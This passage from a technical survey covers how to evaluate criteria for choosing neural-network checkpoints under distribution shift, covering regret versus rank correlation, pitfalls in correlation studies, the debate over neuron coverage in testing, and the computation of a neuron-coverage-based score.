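Suppose the best of 17 checkpoints has 72% target accuracy, the next best has 60%, and the rest are slightly worse. A criterion that swaps only the top two has a Spearman coefficient of 0.998 but a regret of 12 points, because ranks ignore the size of the gap.

Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, worked out the largest regret that a given correlation allows. In Viola's setting, an evaluator such as a robot simulator scores $K$ candidates on several tasks, and someone uses the scores to choose a candidate for each task. A correlation $r$ over the whole table rules out the worst possible regret only if $1-r^2<2.92/K$, which fails at $r=0.9$ for fifteen or more candidates. None of the 51 correlations printed in eleven papers on robot evaluation guaranteed a regret within five points, and the highest, 0.995, allowed 14.4 points. Rank correlations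 give no stronger guarantee.

These are worst cases, and typical regret is much lower. When Viola added small random errors to nine published tables of results, the upper bound on regret implied by the correlation was 31 to 180 times the actual average regret. So a high correlation is still good evidence that a criterion is informative, but it can't replace measuring regret.

In *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?*, Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) measured how often the selection method with the better ranking score chooses the worse model. They compared each pair of six methods on each of 22 tasks. The methods chose among 43 vision-language models, which classify images using text descriptions of the classes. When the ranking score was a version of Kendall's tau restricted to the top five models, the method with the better score chose the worse model in 43.1% of comparisons, with an average accuracy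 loss of 2.46 points. That version of tau uses at most five models, so it is noisier than a tau over all 43.

Kwon and colleagues also divide regret by the spread of the candidates' accuracies, since a regret of four points matters more when the candidates span six points than when they span forty. They leave low outliers out of the spread because a single very weak candidate can make it misleadingly large. In the six-checkpoint example, criterion A's regret is 33% of the full range of accuracies, but 67% of the range without the 60% checkpoint.

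Another remedy is to give the top candidates more weight in the correlation itself. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, scored a million checkpoints from ten training algorithms, using criteria that may look at unlabelled target data. They gave candidate $i$ the weight

$$w_i=\max\!\left(\frac{\text{rank by criterion}}{n},\ \frac{\text{rank by target accuracy}}{n}\right)^{2}$$

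if there are no ties, and computed a weighted Spearman coefficient. A candidate counts heavily if it is near the top of either list, so the coefficient penalizes both choosing a bad model and missing a good one. One criterion based on the network's confidence had a plain coefficient of 0.845 on a shift from photographs to art, but a weighted one of 0.247. Checkpoints with accuracies from 40% to 70% had nearly the same score under it.

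For the six checkpoints, the formula gives −0.27 for A and 0.58 for both B and C, so it ranks A last, as the regret does. Musgrave and colleagues preferred this coefficient to the average accuracy of the top few choices, which is noisier and requires deciding how many choices to count.

### Pitfalls within a training run

In their tests of the coverage score, Liu and colleagues compute Spearman's coefficient within a single run, which gives about 17 checkpoints. If a criterion had no relation to target accuracy and the checkpoints were independent, the coefficient would have a standard error of

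$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{16}}=0.25,$$

and about one run in twenty would give a value beyond ±0.49. Averaging over four target domains and three random trials would reduce the standard error to about 0.07 if all twelve runs were independent.

Neighbouring checkpoints are not independent, because each one is the previous one after a little more training. If the criterion and target accuracy each have a correlation of 0.8 between one checkpoint and the next, a standard large-sample approximation puts the standard error of their rank correlation over 17 checkpoints at about 0.5. The approximation is rough for so few points, but it suggests that a coefficient from one run means very little.

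A criterion can also correlate with performance under shift only because both tend to rise or fall during training. Criterion A rises at every checkpoint, so ranking the checkpoints by training step would give the same order, the same coefficient of 0.60 and the same choice. The step count is a useful baseline for any criterion tested on checkpoints from a single run.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, give a real example of drift. They tracked the path norm, a measure of the size of a network's weights, while training ResNet-50 on pictures of clothing. After the network had fitted all its training examples, the path norm kept rising with the Adam optimizer but slowly fell with stochastic gradient descent. The test error was similar with both optimizers. A criterion that preferred a low path norm would thus favour earlier checkpoints with Adam and later ones with stochastic gradient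 descent.

Early checkpoints can inflate the coefficient because they are poor by every measure. Without the first two checkpoints, the coefficients in the example change from 0.60 to −0.40 for A, from 0.94 to 0.80 for B, and from 0.26 to 0.40 for C. Comparing only the four later checkpoints is closer to the real decision, and the half-point window that Liu, Li and colleagues used serves the same purpose. An experimenter should fix such a cutoff in advance, because the choice can change which criterion looks better.

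Averaging rank correlations over domains can hide a change of sign. Coefficients of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and −0.9 on four target domains have the same average as four coefficients of 0.45, but in the first case the criterion ranks the models in nearly the reverse order on one domain. A team with a new camera site can't tell in advance whether its site is like that one.

Pooling candidates from an easy domain and a hard one into a single correlation can also give a criterion a high coefficient just for telling the domains apart, even if it never orders two models correctly on the same domain. *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance* (2022) reports two kinds of tau to separate these cases. Macro tau is computed separately for each pair of training and test domains, while micro tau pools models trained on different domains and tested on the same one.

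Measured target accuracy is an estimate. A PACS domain has about 2,500 pictures, so at 80% accuracy the standard error is about 0.8 points. If the true accuracies of the later checkpoints also have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, even a criterion that ranked them by true accuracy would have a correlation of only about 0.7 with the measured accuracies. The real limit is probably somewhat higher, because the checkpoints are tested on the same pictures and so share part of the error.

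*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compares more than 40 measures meant to predict the generalization gap, the difference between a network's accuracy on its training data and on new data of the same kind. To show how noise limits rank correlation, the paper includes the true gap plus random noise as one more measure. Noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points reduced this measure's Kendall's tau from 1 to 0.71, and five points reduced it to 0.44. A tau of 0.4 could therefore be close to the best attainable or far below it, depending on the noise.

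Noise also inflates regret. If 17 checkpoints were equally good and their measured accuracies had independent errors of 0.8 points, the highest would be about 1.4 points above the average by luck. Every criterion would appear to lose about 1.4 points. An experimenter can avoid this by finding the best checkpoint on half of the target pictures and measuring all accuracies on the other half.

### Changing one hyperparameter at a time

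A criterion can also correlate with target accuracy because both depend on the same hyperparameter. Suppose deeper networks generalize better and have higher scores. The criterion will rank networks of different depths fairly well, but it may be useless for choosing between two networks of the same depth.

Jiang and colleagues designed their study to expose this. They chose seven hyperparameters (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, weight decay, width and optimizer) and three values of each, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the $3^7=2{,}187$ combinations. Instead of computing one tau over all the networks, they formed groups of three that differed in a single hyperparameter and computed tau within each group. The average over all groups that vary hyperparameter $i$ is $\psi_i$, and the average over the seven hyperparameters is

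$$\Psi=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\psi_i .$$

They tested the idea with an artificial measure based on network depth that orders networks of equal depth at random. Its overall tau was 0.362, but its $\Psi$ was only 0.11. The path norm had an overall tau of 0.373 and a $\Psi$ of 0.311. Two measures can therefore have almost the same overall tau even when one is nearly useless and the other is informative.

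They also trained every network until its training loss reached 0.01, rather than for a fixed number of steps. Otherwise, a measure could do well just by reflecting how far training had progressed. The networks did not stop at exactly 0.01, and even these small differences in loss had a tau of 0.149 with the generalization gap.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that varying one hyperparameter at a time does not prove that a measure causes good generalization. A change in learning rate could still affect the measure and the generalization gap separately. They added a test of whether the measure still predicts the gap once the values of up to two hyperparameters are known, which rules out some of these alternative explanations.

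### Looking for the worst case

In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues argued against averaging rank correlations across settings. They reasoned that a correct theory of generalization should hold in every setting it covers, and an average can hide settings where it fails.

They called each pair of settings that differ in one hyperparameter an environment, such as a change in depth from two to three with everything else fixed. They trained ten networks with different random seeds for each setting, which gives 100 pairs of networks per environment. The sign-error of a measure $C$ in an environment is the share of pairs that it puts in the wrong order,

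$$\mathrm{SE}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[1-\operatorname{sgn}(G'-G)\,\operatorname{sgn}(C'-C)\big],$$

where $G$ and $G'$ are the generalization errors of the two networks. Random guessing gives 0.5. The robust sign-error is the highest value in any environment. A measure that is always right in 90% of environments and always wrong in the other 10% has an average sign-error of 0.1, which corresponds to a $\Psi$ of 0.8, but its robust sign-error is 1.

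"In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization" tested 24 measures on 1.6 million pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. Every measure ranked every pair incorrectly in at least one environment. The results for individual hyperparameters were more useful. Most measures ranked networks well when the amount of training data changed, but nearly all failed in some environment when width or depth changed.

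Dziugaite and colleagues also discarded pairs whose generalization errors were too close to tell apart, since the order of such a pair is mostly chance. Only 328 of their 4,000 environments that varied width remained. Jiang and colleagues had not filtered their pairs, so some of their measures' apparent failures may have been due to noise.

The worst case is a harsh standard for practical selection. By that standard, flipping a coin beats all 24 measures, yet a team would do better with a measure that is right in nine environments out of ten. The proof by Liu, Li and colleagues implies that no measure can meet this standard under distribution shift if the family of targets is unrestricted. A worst-case test therefore needs a stated set of target domains and training changes.

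### What a test under distribution shift would need

In Jiang and colleagues' terms, a correlation within a single run evaluates a criterion on one factor, training time. A fuller test would also compare separate runs that differ only in learning rate, dropout or weight decay. Each environment would combine a target domain with a pair of hyperparameter settings that differ in one value. With three values of each hyperparameter, five seeds and four target domains, this test would take 540 runs and give 324 environments, each with 25 pairs of networks.

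The test would also need to control for source-validation accuracy, as a counterpart to the fixed training loss. On a benchmark with accuracy on the line, where source and target accuracy are strongly correlated, any criterion that rises with source-validation accuracy will also correlate with target accuracy, even if it adds no information. Comparing only pairs of models with nearly the same source-validation accuracy would show whether the criterion adds any.

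Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a test in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with varied hyperparameters and tested them on artificially corrupted and perturbed versions of its images. They computed $\Psi$, sign-errors for each hyperparameter, and regret divided by the gap between the best and worst candidates.

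For one of the three architectures, many measures ranked networks no better than chance when learning rate varied, but did better when weight decay varied. One family of measures, based on how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy, had a $\Psi$ of 0.355 for that architecture and 0.044 and 0.092 for the other two. Averaged over 26 sets of candidates, the best measure had a normalized regret of 0.132, compared with 0.178 for source-validation accuracy and 0.394 for random choice. The 95% intervals for the best measure (0.084 to 0.188) and source-validation accuracy (0.111 to 0.255) overlap substantially, so it is unclear which is better.

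These results are of limited use for model selection because Nakai and colleagues tried to predict the drop from training accuracy to accuracy on the altered pictures, rather than accuracy on the altered pictures itself. A model that does poorly on both sets of pictures has a small drop, so it would count as a good choice. A test of the coverage score should instead use accuracy on the target data.

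The choice of target data can matter as much as the design. *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (2022), by Agostinelli and colleagues, compares criteria for choosing which pretrained network to adapt to a new task. *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (2026) summarizes the results: across 715,000 variations of the experiment, small changes in the set of candidates, the target data or the evaluation measure could change which criterion came out ahead. In the 2022 study, for example, a criterion called GBC won every comparison on CityScapes, a data set of labelled scenes, while one called H-score won on another data set, ADE20k.

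Having many target tasks also makes it possible to estimate uncertainty. *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?* (2026) reports Spearman's coefficient, the share of pairs in the right order and regret, and uses 174 selection tasks to compute intervals for the difference between two criteria. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (2026) gives no intervals for differences between individual models, partly because its three test folds are not independent. Leave-one-domain-out runs are not independent either. With four domains, any two training sets share two source domains, so an interval computed as if the runs were independent would be too narrow.

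## From code coverage to neuron coverage

The coverage score comes from software testing, where engineers measure how much of a program their tests have run. Tests cannot reveal a fault in code they never run. Researchers first applied this idea to neural networks to grade sets of test inputs. Liu and colleagues use it to grade the networks, and this use needs a different justification.

### Code coverage

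Statement coverage is the share of a program's instructions that run at least once during testing. Branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of its conditions, such as the "yes" and "no" of an if-statement, that occur at least once. Suppose a cinema's ticket program has four instructions: set the price to ten dollars, check whether the buyer is under 12, lower the price to five dollars if so, and print the price. A test with a 30-year-old buyer runs three of the four, so statement coverage is 75% and branch coverage is 50%. Adding an 8-year-old buyer brings both to 100%.

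Some safety standards set targets for code coverage. For example, ECSS-E-ST-40C, a European standard for space software, sets a target of 100% statement coverage at two critical levels (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018, *DeepGauge*).

Tests with full coverage can still miss what testers call a bug of omission, where the programmer leaves out something the program should do. If the cinema had promised free tickets to people over 65 and the programmer forgot to add this rule, the two tests would still run every instruction, and both would pass.

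### Counting activated neurons

Code coverage says almost nothing about a neural network, because every input runs the same lines of code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run 100% of the code of each of their 15 networks. What differs between inputs is which neurons respond strongly, so they defined neuron coverage as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one test input:

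$$\mathrm{NC}(T)=\frac{\big|\{n\in N:\ \mathrm{out}(n,x)>t\ \text{for some}\ x\in T\}\big|}{|N|}.$$

$N$ is the set of neurons and $T$ the set of test inputs. (The formula printed in the paper has "for all" in place of "for some", but the text and the experiments use "for some".) Here is a small case with a threshold of 0.5:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
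| Picture 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Picture 1 alone activates neurons 1 and 3, so coverage is 50%. Picture 2 also activates neuron 2, which raises coverage to 75%. A tester would then look for a picture that activates neuron 4.

With a threshold of 0.75, ten inputs never covered more than 33.1% of a network's neurons, and they covered at most 1.5% in the three ImageNet networks. This shows that neuron coverage can still increase when code coverage is already at its maximum. Pei and colleagues also took it as evidence that neuron coverage is the better measure, but a measure can be low without being informative. Their test with handwritten digits is more relevant because it shows that the set of activated neurons reflects what is in the picture. Two pictures of the same digit shared 74.2 activated neurons on average, out of about 84 each, while pictures of different digits shared 45.9.

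DeepXplore also searches for faults by altering an input until several networks trained for the same task disagree. At least one of them is then probably wrong, so the search can find faults without anyone labeling the input. Pei and colleagues ran this search on images of digits with and without a bonus for activating new neurons. In three runs, the bonus made the altered images more varied but raised neuron coverage by only one or two percentage points, and the search found fewer disagreements (776 instead of 871 in one run). They considered this a good trade because many disagreements can have the same cause.

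### Dividing each neuron's range

A threshold reduces a neuron's output to "on" or "off". Ma and colleagues wanted a finer measure. They ran the training data through the network and recorded each neuron's lowest and highest output. They divided this range into $k$ equal sections and counted how many sections the test inputs reach, a measure they called $k$-multisection neuron coverage:

$$\mathrm{KMNC}(T,k)=\frac{\sum_{n\in N}\big|\{i:\ \phi(x,n)\in S_i^n\ \text{for some}\ x\in T\}\big|}{k\,|N|},$$

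where $\phi(x,n)$ is the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$ and $S_i^n$ is the $i$-th section of its range.

If a neuron's training outputs ranged from 0 to 1 and $k=4$, test outputs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 reach only the lowest and highest of the four sections, so coverage is 50%. A test output of 1.3 lies outside the training range, in what Ma and colleagues call the corner-case region. They count such outputs separately with neuron boundary coverage, the share of all regions above and below the training ranges that some test input reaches. This neuron has two such regions and the test inputs reach one of them, so its boundary coverage is 50%.

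On LeNet-4, a small digit network, 10,000 ordinary test images reached 70.4% of the sections with $k=1{,}000$ and 39.7% with $k=10{,}000$. The second figure is low partly because each neuron had as many sections as there were images. Even if a neuron's outputs were spread evenly, 10,000 random values would land in only about 63% of 10,000 sections. Coverage therefore depends heavily on the amount of data relative to the number of sections.

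Ma and colleagues then added 10,000 adversarial images, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. The method that raised coverage most increased LeNet-4's coverage from 39.7% to 52.3% of sections and from 9.1% to 16.2% of corner-case regions. They concluded that higher coverage may mean a better chance of finding defects. But the added images doubled the size of the set, and adding images cannot lower coverage, so ordinary images would also have produced some of the increase.

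### Grading the model instead of the tests

Coverage depends on a data set and a network. In testing, the network is fixed and the tester compares data sets. If one set of inputs covers 40% and another 60%, the second has exercised the network more thoroughly. Low coverage is a reason to collect more inputs. In model selection, the training data are fixed and the networks differ, so low coverage counts against the network.

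Some of the testing criteria don't work on the training data. Neuron boundary coverage is zero for every candidate model, because the training data define the edges of the corner-case regions and so never reach those regions. Multisection coverage still works, because the training data can cover more of each neuron's range in one model than in another.

How networks rank by coverage depends on the criterion. Ma and colleagues ran the same 5,000 ImageNet pictures through ResNet-50 and VGG-19. With 10,000 sections, multisection coverage was higher for ResNet-50 (22.8%) than for VGG-19 (13.5%). Top-1 neuron coverage, the share of neurons that are the most active in their layer for at least one input, was higher for VGG-19 (58.8%) than for ResNet-50 (26.8%).

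It is also unclear whether a fuller range makes a network better. Suppose two networks each have one neuron that separates coyotes from bobcats, and the training data contain two coyotes and two bobcats.

| | Coyotes | Bobcats | Sections reached (of 4) | Smallest gap between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.0, 0.1 | 0.9, 1.0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Network B | 0.0, 0.3 | 0.6, 1.0 | 4 | 0.3 |

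Network B has twice the coverage. But if a new site shifts every output by 0.2, a cut-off halfway between the classes still works for A and makes a mistake for B. The argument for B is that an unusual bobcat might produce an output of 0.5, and A's later layers never received such a value in training. We need experiments to find out which effect is larger, because it doesn't follow from the definition of coverage.

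### Testing the inference from coverage to safety

*Neuron Coverage-Guided Domain Generalization* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the reasoning behind the switch to neuron coverage and uses it to justify a training method. The argument is that neurons that stay inactive during training can become active on shifted data and cause mistakes that nobody has had a chance to find. A network should therefore be safer if the training data have exercised its neurons more fully. The evidence is stronger for some steps of this argument than for others.

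There is good evidence that ordinary data leave many neuron states unvisited. The outputs for the 10,000 digit images missed almost 30% of LeNet-4's 1,000 sections per neuron, although they would have reached practically all of them if they had been spread evenly. The outputs therefore cluster, and outputs for the training data presumably cluster in much the same way.

The success of Liu and colleagues' detection method makes it fairly clear that unfamiliar data produce states that are rare on the training data. But familiar data produce them too. In LeNet-1, an even smaller digit network, ordinary test images reached 43.3% of the corner-case regions.

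The link between unvisited states and errors is much weaker. Ma and colleagues themselves found that defects could lie both inside and outside the training range. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports from a preliminary exploration that adversarial examples were spread throughout the finely divided space of neuron states, while natural inputs were sparse in it. If errors are possible almost everywhere in that space, a state isn't safe just because the training data visited it. However, adversarial examples are deliberately constructed to cause errors, and camera-trap images are not.

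For a camera trap, the more serious problem is that errors can come from a new combination of familiar neuron values. In the earlier example of bobcats on rocks and coyotes on grass, suppose one neuron responds to a bobcat's shape and another to rocks. Both neurons are high on the bobcat training pictures and low on the coyote ones, so coverage is full if each neuron's range is divided into two sections. At the new site, a bobcat walks past grass, so the first neuron is high and the second is low. Per-neuron coverage cannot detect this combination because each value already occurred in training.

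The last step in the argument is that models with higher coverage make fewer errors after a shift. Liu and colleagues report this correlation for several architectures and data sets. Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, tested a related claim by training networks to spread each neuron's activations evenly over a range. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under one attack from 13% to 28% but left it at 14% under another. When they altered images to increase coverage, the network trained for coverage classified 58% correctly, and the ordinary network 81%. They found no clear correlation between coverage and adversarial robustness. This is only indirect evidence against the coverage score, because robustness to attacks differs from robustness to a new camera site.

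### The dispute over neuron coverage in testing

Software engineers have argued for years about whether neuron coverage works even for its original purpose. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) made the most detailed case against it in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took two standard algorithms for making adversarial images and added a term that pushes a layer's activations to be more even, which raises neuron coverage. Using eight networks and many settings, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each.

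They then asked whether test sets with higher coverage were better in three ways, and counted a correlation as support only if it was at least 0.7.

| Quality of the test set | Correlations of at least 0.7 (of 64) | Negative correlations (of 64) |
|---|---|---|
| Finds more defects (the share of images that fool the network) | 2 | 33 |
| Contains natural-looking images | 1 | 44 |
| Leads the network to predict all classes about equally often | 3 | 21 |

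The correlation between coverage and defect detection also depended on the attack algorithm. For one digit network at a threshold of 0.2, it was 0.76 with one algorithm and −0.16 with the other.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also showed that it can be easier for a search to raise coverage by making images look like one digit than by exercising the network in varied ways. Images of the digit 8 activate more neurons than images of most other digits. They started with 30 images of each digit and raised coverage by about 40%, after which 45% of the network's predictions were "8".

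Some of this is less damaging than it looks. A search that must both fool the network and even out its activations will naturally fool it less often. Average attack success fell from 65% without the term that evens out activations to 35% with its largest weight. The 0.7 cut-off for correlations is also strict. ResNet-56 had correlations between 0.5 and 0.6 in five of its eight settings, and these all count as failures. Harel-Canada and colleagues warned against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, but they did not call it useless. They drew a comparison with an earlier finding that code coverage itself is not strongly correlated with how well tests find faults.

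*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) replicated work by Yan and colleagues, who had found a coverage-driven method worse than a gradient-based one at both uncovering defects and making networks more robust. Most neuron-based criteria have also been little help in judging a data set's diversity, improving retraining or guiding test generation. A criterion based on the network's output probabilities did much better at these tasks.

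Defenders of simple neuron coverage have mostly conceded its limits and tried to improve it. When a blogger raised bugs of omission, such as a self-driving network never trained on left-side traffic, Pei and colleagues agreed that full neuron coverage does not guarantee finding every possible bug. In their reply, quoted in Foretellix's *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems* (2017), they said they were thinking about covering paths through the network as well as single neurons.

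Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accepted that existing criteria show little correlation with the quality of a test set. They attributed this to those criteria treating neurons one at a time and cutting continuous outputs into pieces. Their replacement, neural coverage (NLC), measures how all the neurons in a layer vary together by averaging the absolute values in the covariance matrix of their outputs, then sums these averages over all layers. It has no thresholds or sections to set, and it outperformed the earlier criteria in their experiments.

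Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, replied that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. Adding tests should never lower coverage, but it can lower NLC. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring any input that doesn't raise the value, but then the result depends on the order of the inputs. The final value is 62.5 if +5 and −5 come first, and 100 if +10 and −10 come first. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest value was up to 10.42% below the highest.

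Kim and colleagues raised two more problems with NLC. It has no upper limit, so a tester can't know when to stop. And although it is supposed to describe all layers, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every network they tried. They also disputed the evidence that NLC works, which relied on an assumed ordering of test sets from weak to strong. When they made 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 network, the supposedly stronger test set exposed 44 and the weaker one 46. The difference is tiny, but it shows that the assumed ordering can fail. They still thought NLC could be useful for guiding automatic test generation.

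### Which objections matter when the data are fixed

Several of these criticisms concern generating test inputs, so they don't apply to model selection. Nobody generates pictures to raise the score, so there is no risk of producing unnatural pictures or too many 8s. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured correlations across test sets for one network, which don't show how coverage varies between networks. The effect of adding tests is also irrelevant, since every candidate gets the same training data. The order of the inputs doesn't matter if we compute the covariances once over all the data.

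NLC's lack of an upper limit is a worse problem for selecting models than for testing them. In many networks, doubling a layer's outputs and halving the weights applied to them leaves every prediction unchanged. The covariances in that layer become four times as large, so NLC would rank two classifiers that make identical predictions differently. Multisection coverage avoids this because each neuron's range doubles along with its outputs. A layer that dominates the NLC total would also dominate the ranking of models.

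The choice of threshold also matters more when comparing models. Researchers measured neuron coverage in four language models, from OPT-125M (125 million parameters) to Gemma 2 (27 billion), and set the thresholds to 0.1, 0.25, 0.75 and 50 because activations differ so much between models. This is reasonable when each model is graded separately on several test sets, but a ranking of the four models by coverage would partly reflect the thresholds.

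Neuron coverage, like code coverage, misses bugs of omission. If the training pictures contain no snow, a network may never develop a neuron that responds to snow, yet tests can still cover all its existing neurons. The objection that coverage measures the wrong unit also carries over to single neurons. Harel-Canada and colleagues argued that many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things, which is still disputed, and that $n$ neurons that are each on or off have $2^n$ possible patterns, of which coverage captures almost none. The second point would hold even if every neuron had one clear meaning, as in the example of the bobcat on grass.

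## How the coverage score is computed

Ma and colleagues check whether the data reach each section of a neuron's range. Liu and colleagues keep the sections but replace the neuron's raw output with an activation state, a number between 0 and 1 that also depends on how strongly the neuron affects the prediction. They also count how many training pictures land in each section, so a single odd picture may not be enough to cover a section fully. To compute the coverage score, they cap these counts and average them over all sections and neurons.

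The calculation uses only the source-domain training images that the candidate model classifies correctly. Liu and colleagues leave out misclassified images to reduce noise.

### The activation state

For each picture, the calculation starts from the outputs of one layer near the end of the network. In ResNets this is layer 4, the last block before the classifier, which has 512 neurons in ResNet-18 and 2,048 in ResNet-50. The other candidate models are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and combine information across them through attention layers. For these, Liu and colleagues use the attention layer of block 11, the last block, which has 192 neurons in the smaller model (ViT-t16) and 768 in the larger (ViT-b16). In an early version of the paper they used a different part of the same block, with four times as many neurons.

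A ResNet neuron produces a grid of outputs, one for each region of the image, so an implementation has to reduce them to one number. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.nac*, a third-party implementation labelled as AI-coded, averages the grid.

Let $z$ be the vector of $N$ outputs. The rest of the network turns $z$ into one raw score per class, the logits $a_1,\dots,a_C$, and then into probabilities $p_k=e^{a_k}/\sum_j e^{a_j}$. Let $u$ be the uniform vector, which gives every class the probability $1/C$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the prediction is from uniform:

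$$D=\sum_{k=1}^{C}u_k\log\frac{u_k}{p_k}=-\frac1C\sum_{k=1}^{C}\log p_k-\log C.$$

$D$ is zero if the network gives all classes the same probability, and it grows as the prediction becomes more lopsided. Backpropagation, the procedure that also computes gradients during training, gives the derivative of $D$ with respect to each neuron's output. The activation state of neuron $n$ is the output times this derivative, squashed by a sigmoid function with steepness $\alpha$:

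$$\hat z_n=\sigma\!\left(z_n\frac{\partial D}{\partial z_n}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}.$$

The derivative has a simple form at the logits. Since $\log p_k=a_k-\log\sum_j e^{a_j}$, the divergence is

$$D=-\frac1C\sum_k a_k+\log\sum_j e^{a_j}-\log C,$$

and differentiating with respect to $a_k$ gives

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial a_k}=-\frac1C+\frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}=p_k-u_k.$$

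By the chain rule, the state is then

$$\hat z_n=\sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{C} z_n\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial z_n}\,(p_k-u_k)\right).$$

The output $z_n$ measures how strongly the neuron responds to the picture, and $\partial a_k/\partial z_n$ measures how much the logit for class $k$ changes with that response. Their product, called input times gradient, is a common estimate of a neuron's contribution to a logit. The last factor, $p_k-u_k$, weights this contribution by how far the probability of class $k$ is above or below chance.

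The formula doesn't use labels. The gradient of the usual training loss with respect to the logits is $p_k-y_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. This difference approaches zero once the network fits a picture, so nearly all states would have about the same value on well-fitted training data. The formula instead uses the difference between $p_k$ and the uniform probability, which stays large when the prediction is confident.

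For example, suppose a network has four classes, and one of its neurons raises the bobcat logit by 0.3 per unit of output and lowers each of the other three by 0.1. The neuron outputs 2 for all four pictures in the table, and only the network's predicted probabilities differ.

| Probabilities (bobcat, coyote, deer, rabbit) | Output × derivative | State, $\alpha=1$ | State, $\alpha=10$ | State, $\alpha=100$ |
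|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05, 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 | −0.16 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The neutral state is 0.5. A neuron is in this state if its output is zero, if it has no effect on the logits, or if the network gives every class the same probability. A state near 0 means that the neuron pushes against the network's prediction, as the bobcat neuron does when the network predicts coyote with high confidence.

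Liu and colleagues tested the three factors separately on the detection task, using ImageNet. They measured the share of unfamiliar pictures a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. This share was 45.7% with the raw output alone, between 43.4% and 49.3% with any two factors, and 26.9% with all three. Combining all three clearly helps detection, but the test does not show whether it also helps in choosing between models.

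### From states to one score

Each neuron now has one state per training picture. Let $\kappa_n$ be the probability density of these states for neuron $n$. The coverage function is

$$\Phi_n(\hat z)=\frac{\min(\kappa_n(\hat z),\,r)}{r},$$

where $r$ is the density at which a state counts as fully covered. The coverage score of the model is the area under this function, averaged over neurons:

$$G=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\int_0^1\Phi_n(\xi)\,d\xi.$$

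In practice, a histogram replaces the density. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins, and $O_{n,m}$ is the number of pictures whose state for neuron $n$ falls in bin $m$. The bin-filling threshold $O^*$ is the number of pictures that a bin needs to count as fully covered. For equal bins, the score is

$$G\approx\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\min\!\left(\frac{O_{n,m}}{O^*},\,1\right).$$

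The two thresholds are related by $r=O^*/(|X|h)$, where $|X|$ is the number of pictures and $h$ is the width of a bin. Liu and colleagues prefer to set $O^*$ because a good value of $r$ is hard to find when it depends on things like the size of the data set. But fixing $O^*$ does not remove this dependence, because with twice as many pictures the same $O^*$ corresponds to half the density.

A model with two neurons, five equal bins and 100 correctly classified pictures is enough to show how the threshold works.

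| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Bin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 60 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 96 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the threshold $O^*=20$, neuron 1 fills its first two bins, half of the third and a quarter of the fourth, so its score is $(1+1+0.5+0.25+0)/5=0.55$. Neuron 2 scores $(1+0.2)/5=0.24$. The model's score is the average of the two, 0.395. Other thresholds give different scores from the same counts.

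| Threshold $O^*$ | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the threshold is no higher than the smallest nonzero count, the score is just the share of occupied bins, so a bin with one picture counts as much as a bin with sixty. This is the multisection coverage of Ma and colleagues, applied to states. If the threshold is at least as high as every count, no bin reaches the cap and the score is

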